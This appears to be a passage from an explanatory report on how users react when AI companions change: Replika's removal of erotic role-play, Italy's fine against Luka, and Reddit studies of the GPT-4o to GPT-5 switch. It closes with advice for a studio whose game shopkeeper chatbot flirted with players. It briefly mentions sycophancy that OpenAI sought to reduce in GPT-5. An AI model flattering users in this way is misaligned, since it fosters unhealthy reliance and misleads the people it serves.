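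Luka issued no statement to prepare people for the change, according to the news report *Hot Bot Turns Cold*. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users said that the company had confirmed the removal. Some customers reported getting refunds. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companions, including the erotic role-play. Newer users didn't get this option. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, said the only way to make up for the loss was to give users back their partners "exactly the way they were".

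The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a final decision dated April 10, 2025, according to EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. Garante's *AI*, a press statement from that May, says that as of February 2, 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to check ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka introduced later were still deficient in several respects. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into the data behind Replika's model. Luka was appealing when the statement came out. Boles reports that the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026.

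The regulator's findings concerned children, age checks and data. Judged by those findings, Luka corrected the wrong layer, or at least only one of several, when it removed erotic role-play. The removal did limit what a child could encounter, and complaints of harassment fell afterwards. But it also took the feature away from consenting adults worldwide, while the age checks remained poor. Better checks would have kept more children out without changing anyone's companion, though building them within 20 days would have been hard.

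### How users react when a chatbot changes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues later compared Replika's change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

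These are percentages of posts, not of users. People who post on such forums are likely to be unusually devoted, and most of ChatGPT's users probably never wrote about the change. The researchers counted words, so they can't tell who was clinically depressed. Upset people also post more, which raises the negative share even if the number of contented users stays the same. In the team's earlier analysis of 12,793 Replika posts, the daily total rose from 93 to 374.

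That analysis also raises some doubt about the size of the increase. Its daily counts show that about 25% of posts were negative before the change and 38% after, a rise of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 in the earlier study. The earlier study covered a slightly shorter period, and it may also have selected posts differently or used different software to classify them. The increase itself still seems real. No similar rise occurred at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad, and 60 of those posts linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

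Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a similar reaction to GPT-5 using a different method. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose by 10.3 points, then fell part of the way back with GPT-5.1. But new models don't always cause a backlash. Around the release of Anthropic's Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points, apparently because people liked its coding tool.

OpenAI intended some of the changes that users complained about. Its *Helping people when they need it most* lists avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and reducing sycophancy among GPT-5's improvements. A user who relied on GPT-4o's warmth could experience those improvements as coldness, so a company can't judge from complaints alone whether its correction was wrong.

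### Notice, gradual change and a way back

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka changed Replika without warning, and the reaction was stronger on Replika's forums. This is weak evidence that advance notice makes users react less strongly, because the cases also differed in other ways. Replika's users had mostly come for a relationship, many had paid for romance, and the companion's new replies were outright rejections. Neither company gave notice to only a random half of its users, so the effect of notice can't be separated from these differences.

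The only remedy with experimental support is letting users return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 51, or 39 if the company let them return to the original. The option clearly helped, but 39 is still far above the 8 averaged by those who imagined that their companion hadn't changed. Oddly, offering this last group the option raised their score to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Imagined grief may also differ from real grief.

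Even an improvement can upset people. In a second experiment, improving a companion's language skills raised the average mourning score from 14 to 21. The score was 40 when the improved companion could also love hundreds of users at once. New abilities that affect the relationship seem to upset people much more than technical ones.

How a company explains a change may also matter. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post summarising MIT Media Lab research, says that distress depends less on the technical change than on how the user interprets it. Luka's users had to work out for themselves why their partner was rejecting them.

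These studies didn't test gradual change, which sounds kinder than abrupt change but leaves unwanted behaviour in place for longer. That delay is unacceptable if children are getting romantic replies, so the shopkeeper's studio should stop those immediately and avoid changing anything else in the same update. Less of the shopkeeper seems lost if she keeps her voice, her bad jokes and her memory of a player's shipwreck. The studio can't offer players a way back to the romantic replies, because the game is for 13-year-olds.

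These precautions are worth taking even when only a small share of users choose a model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it, yet more than 22,000 people signed a petition to bring it back. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* reports that OpenAI had built some of the old model's warmth into newer ones, but some users still mourned the original. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* describes a hypothetical in which the same thing happens to players who have spent 1,000 hours in intimate conversation with Garrus, a popular character from the *Mass Effect* games.

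The studio that runs the shopkeeper chatbot can show players a short notice before they next talk to her: "A mistake in our instructions made the shopkeeper flirt with some customers. We have corrected it. She still remembers your voyages, and you did nothing wrong." The last clause is for players who might otherwise take her change of manner as a rejection. Her first reply afterwards should be something like "You again! Lamps are on the left", not a request to change the subject.
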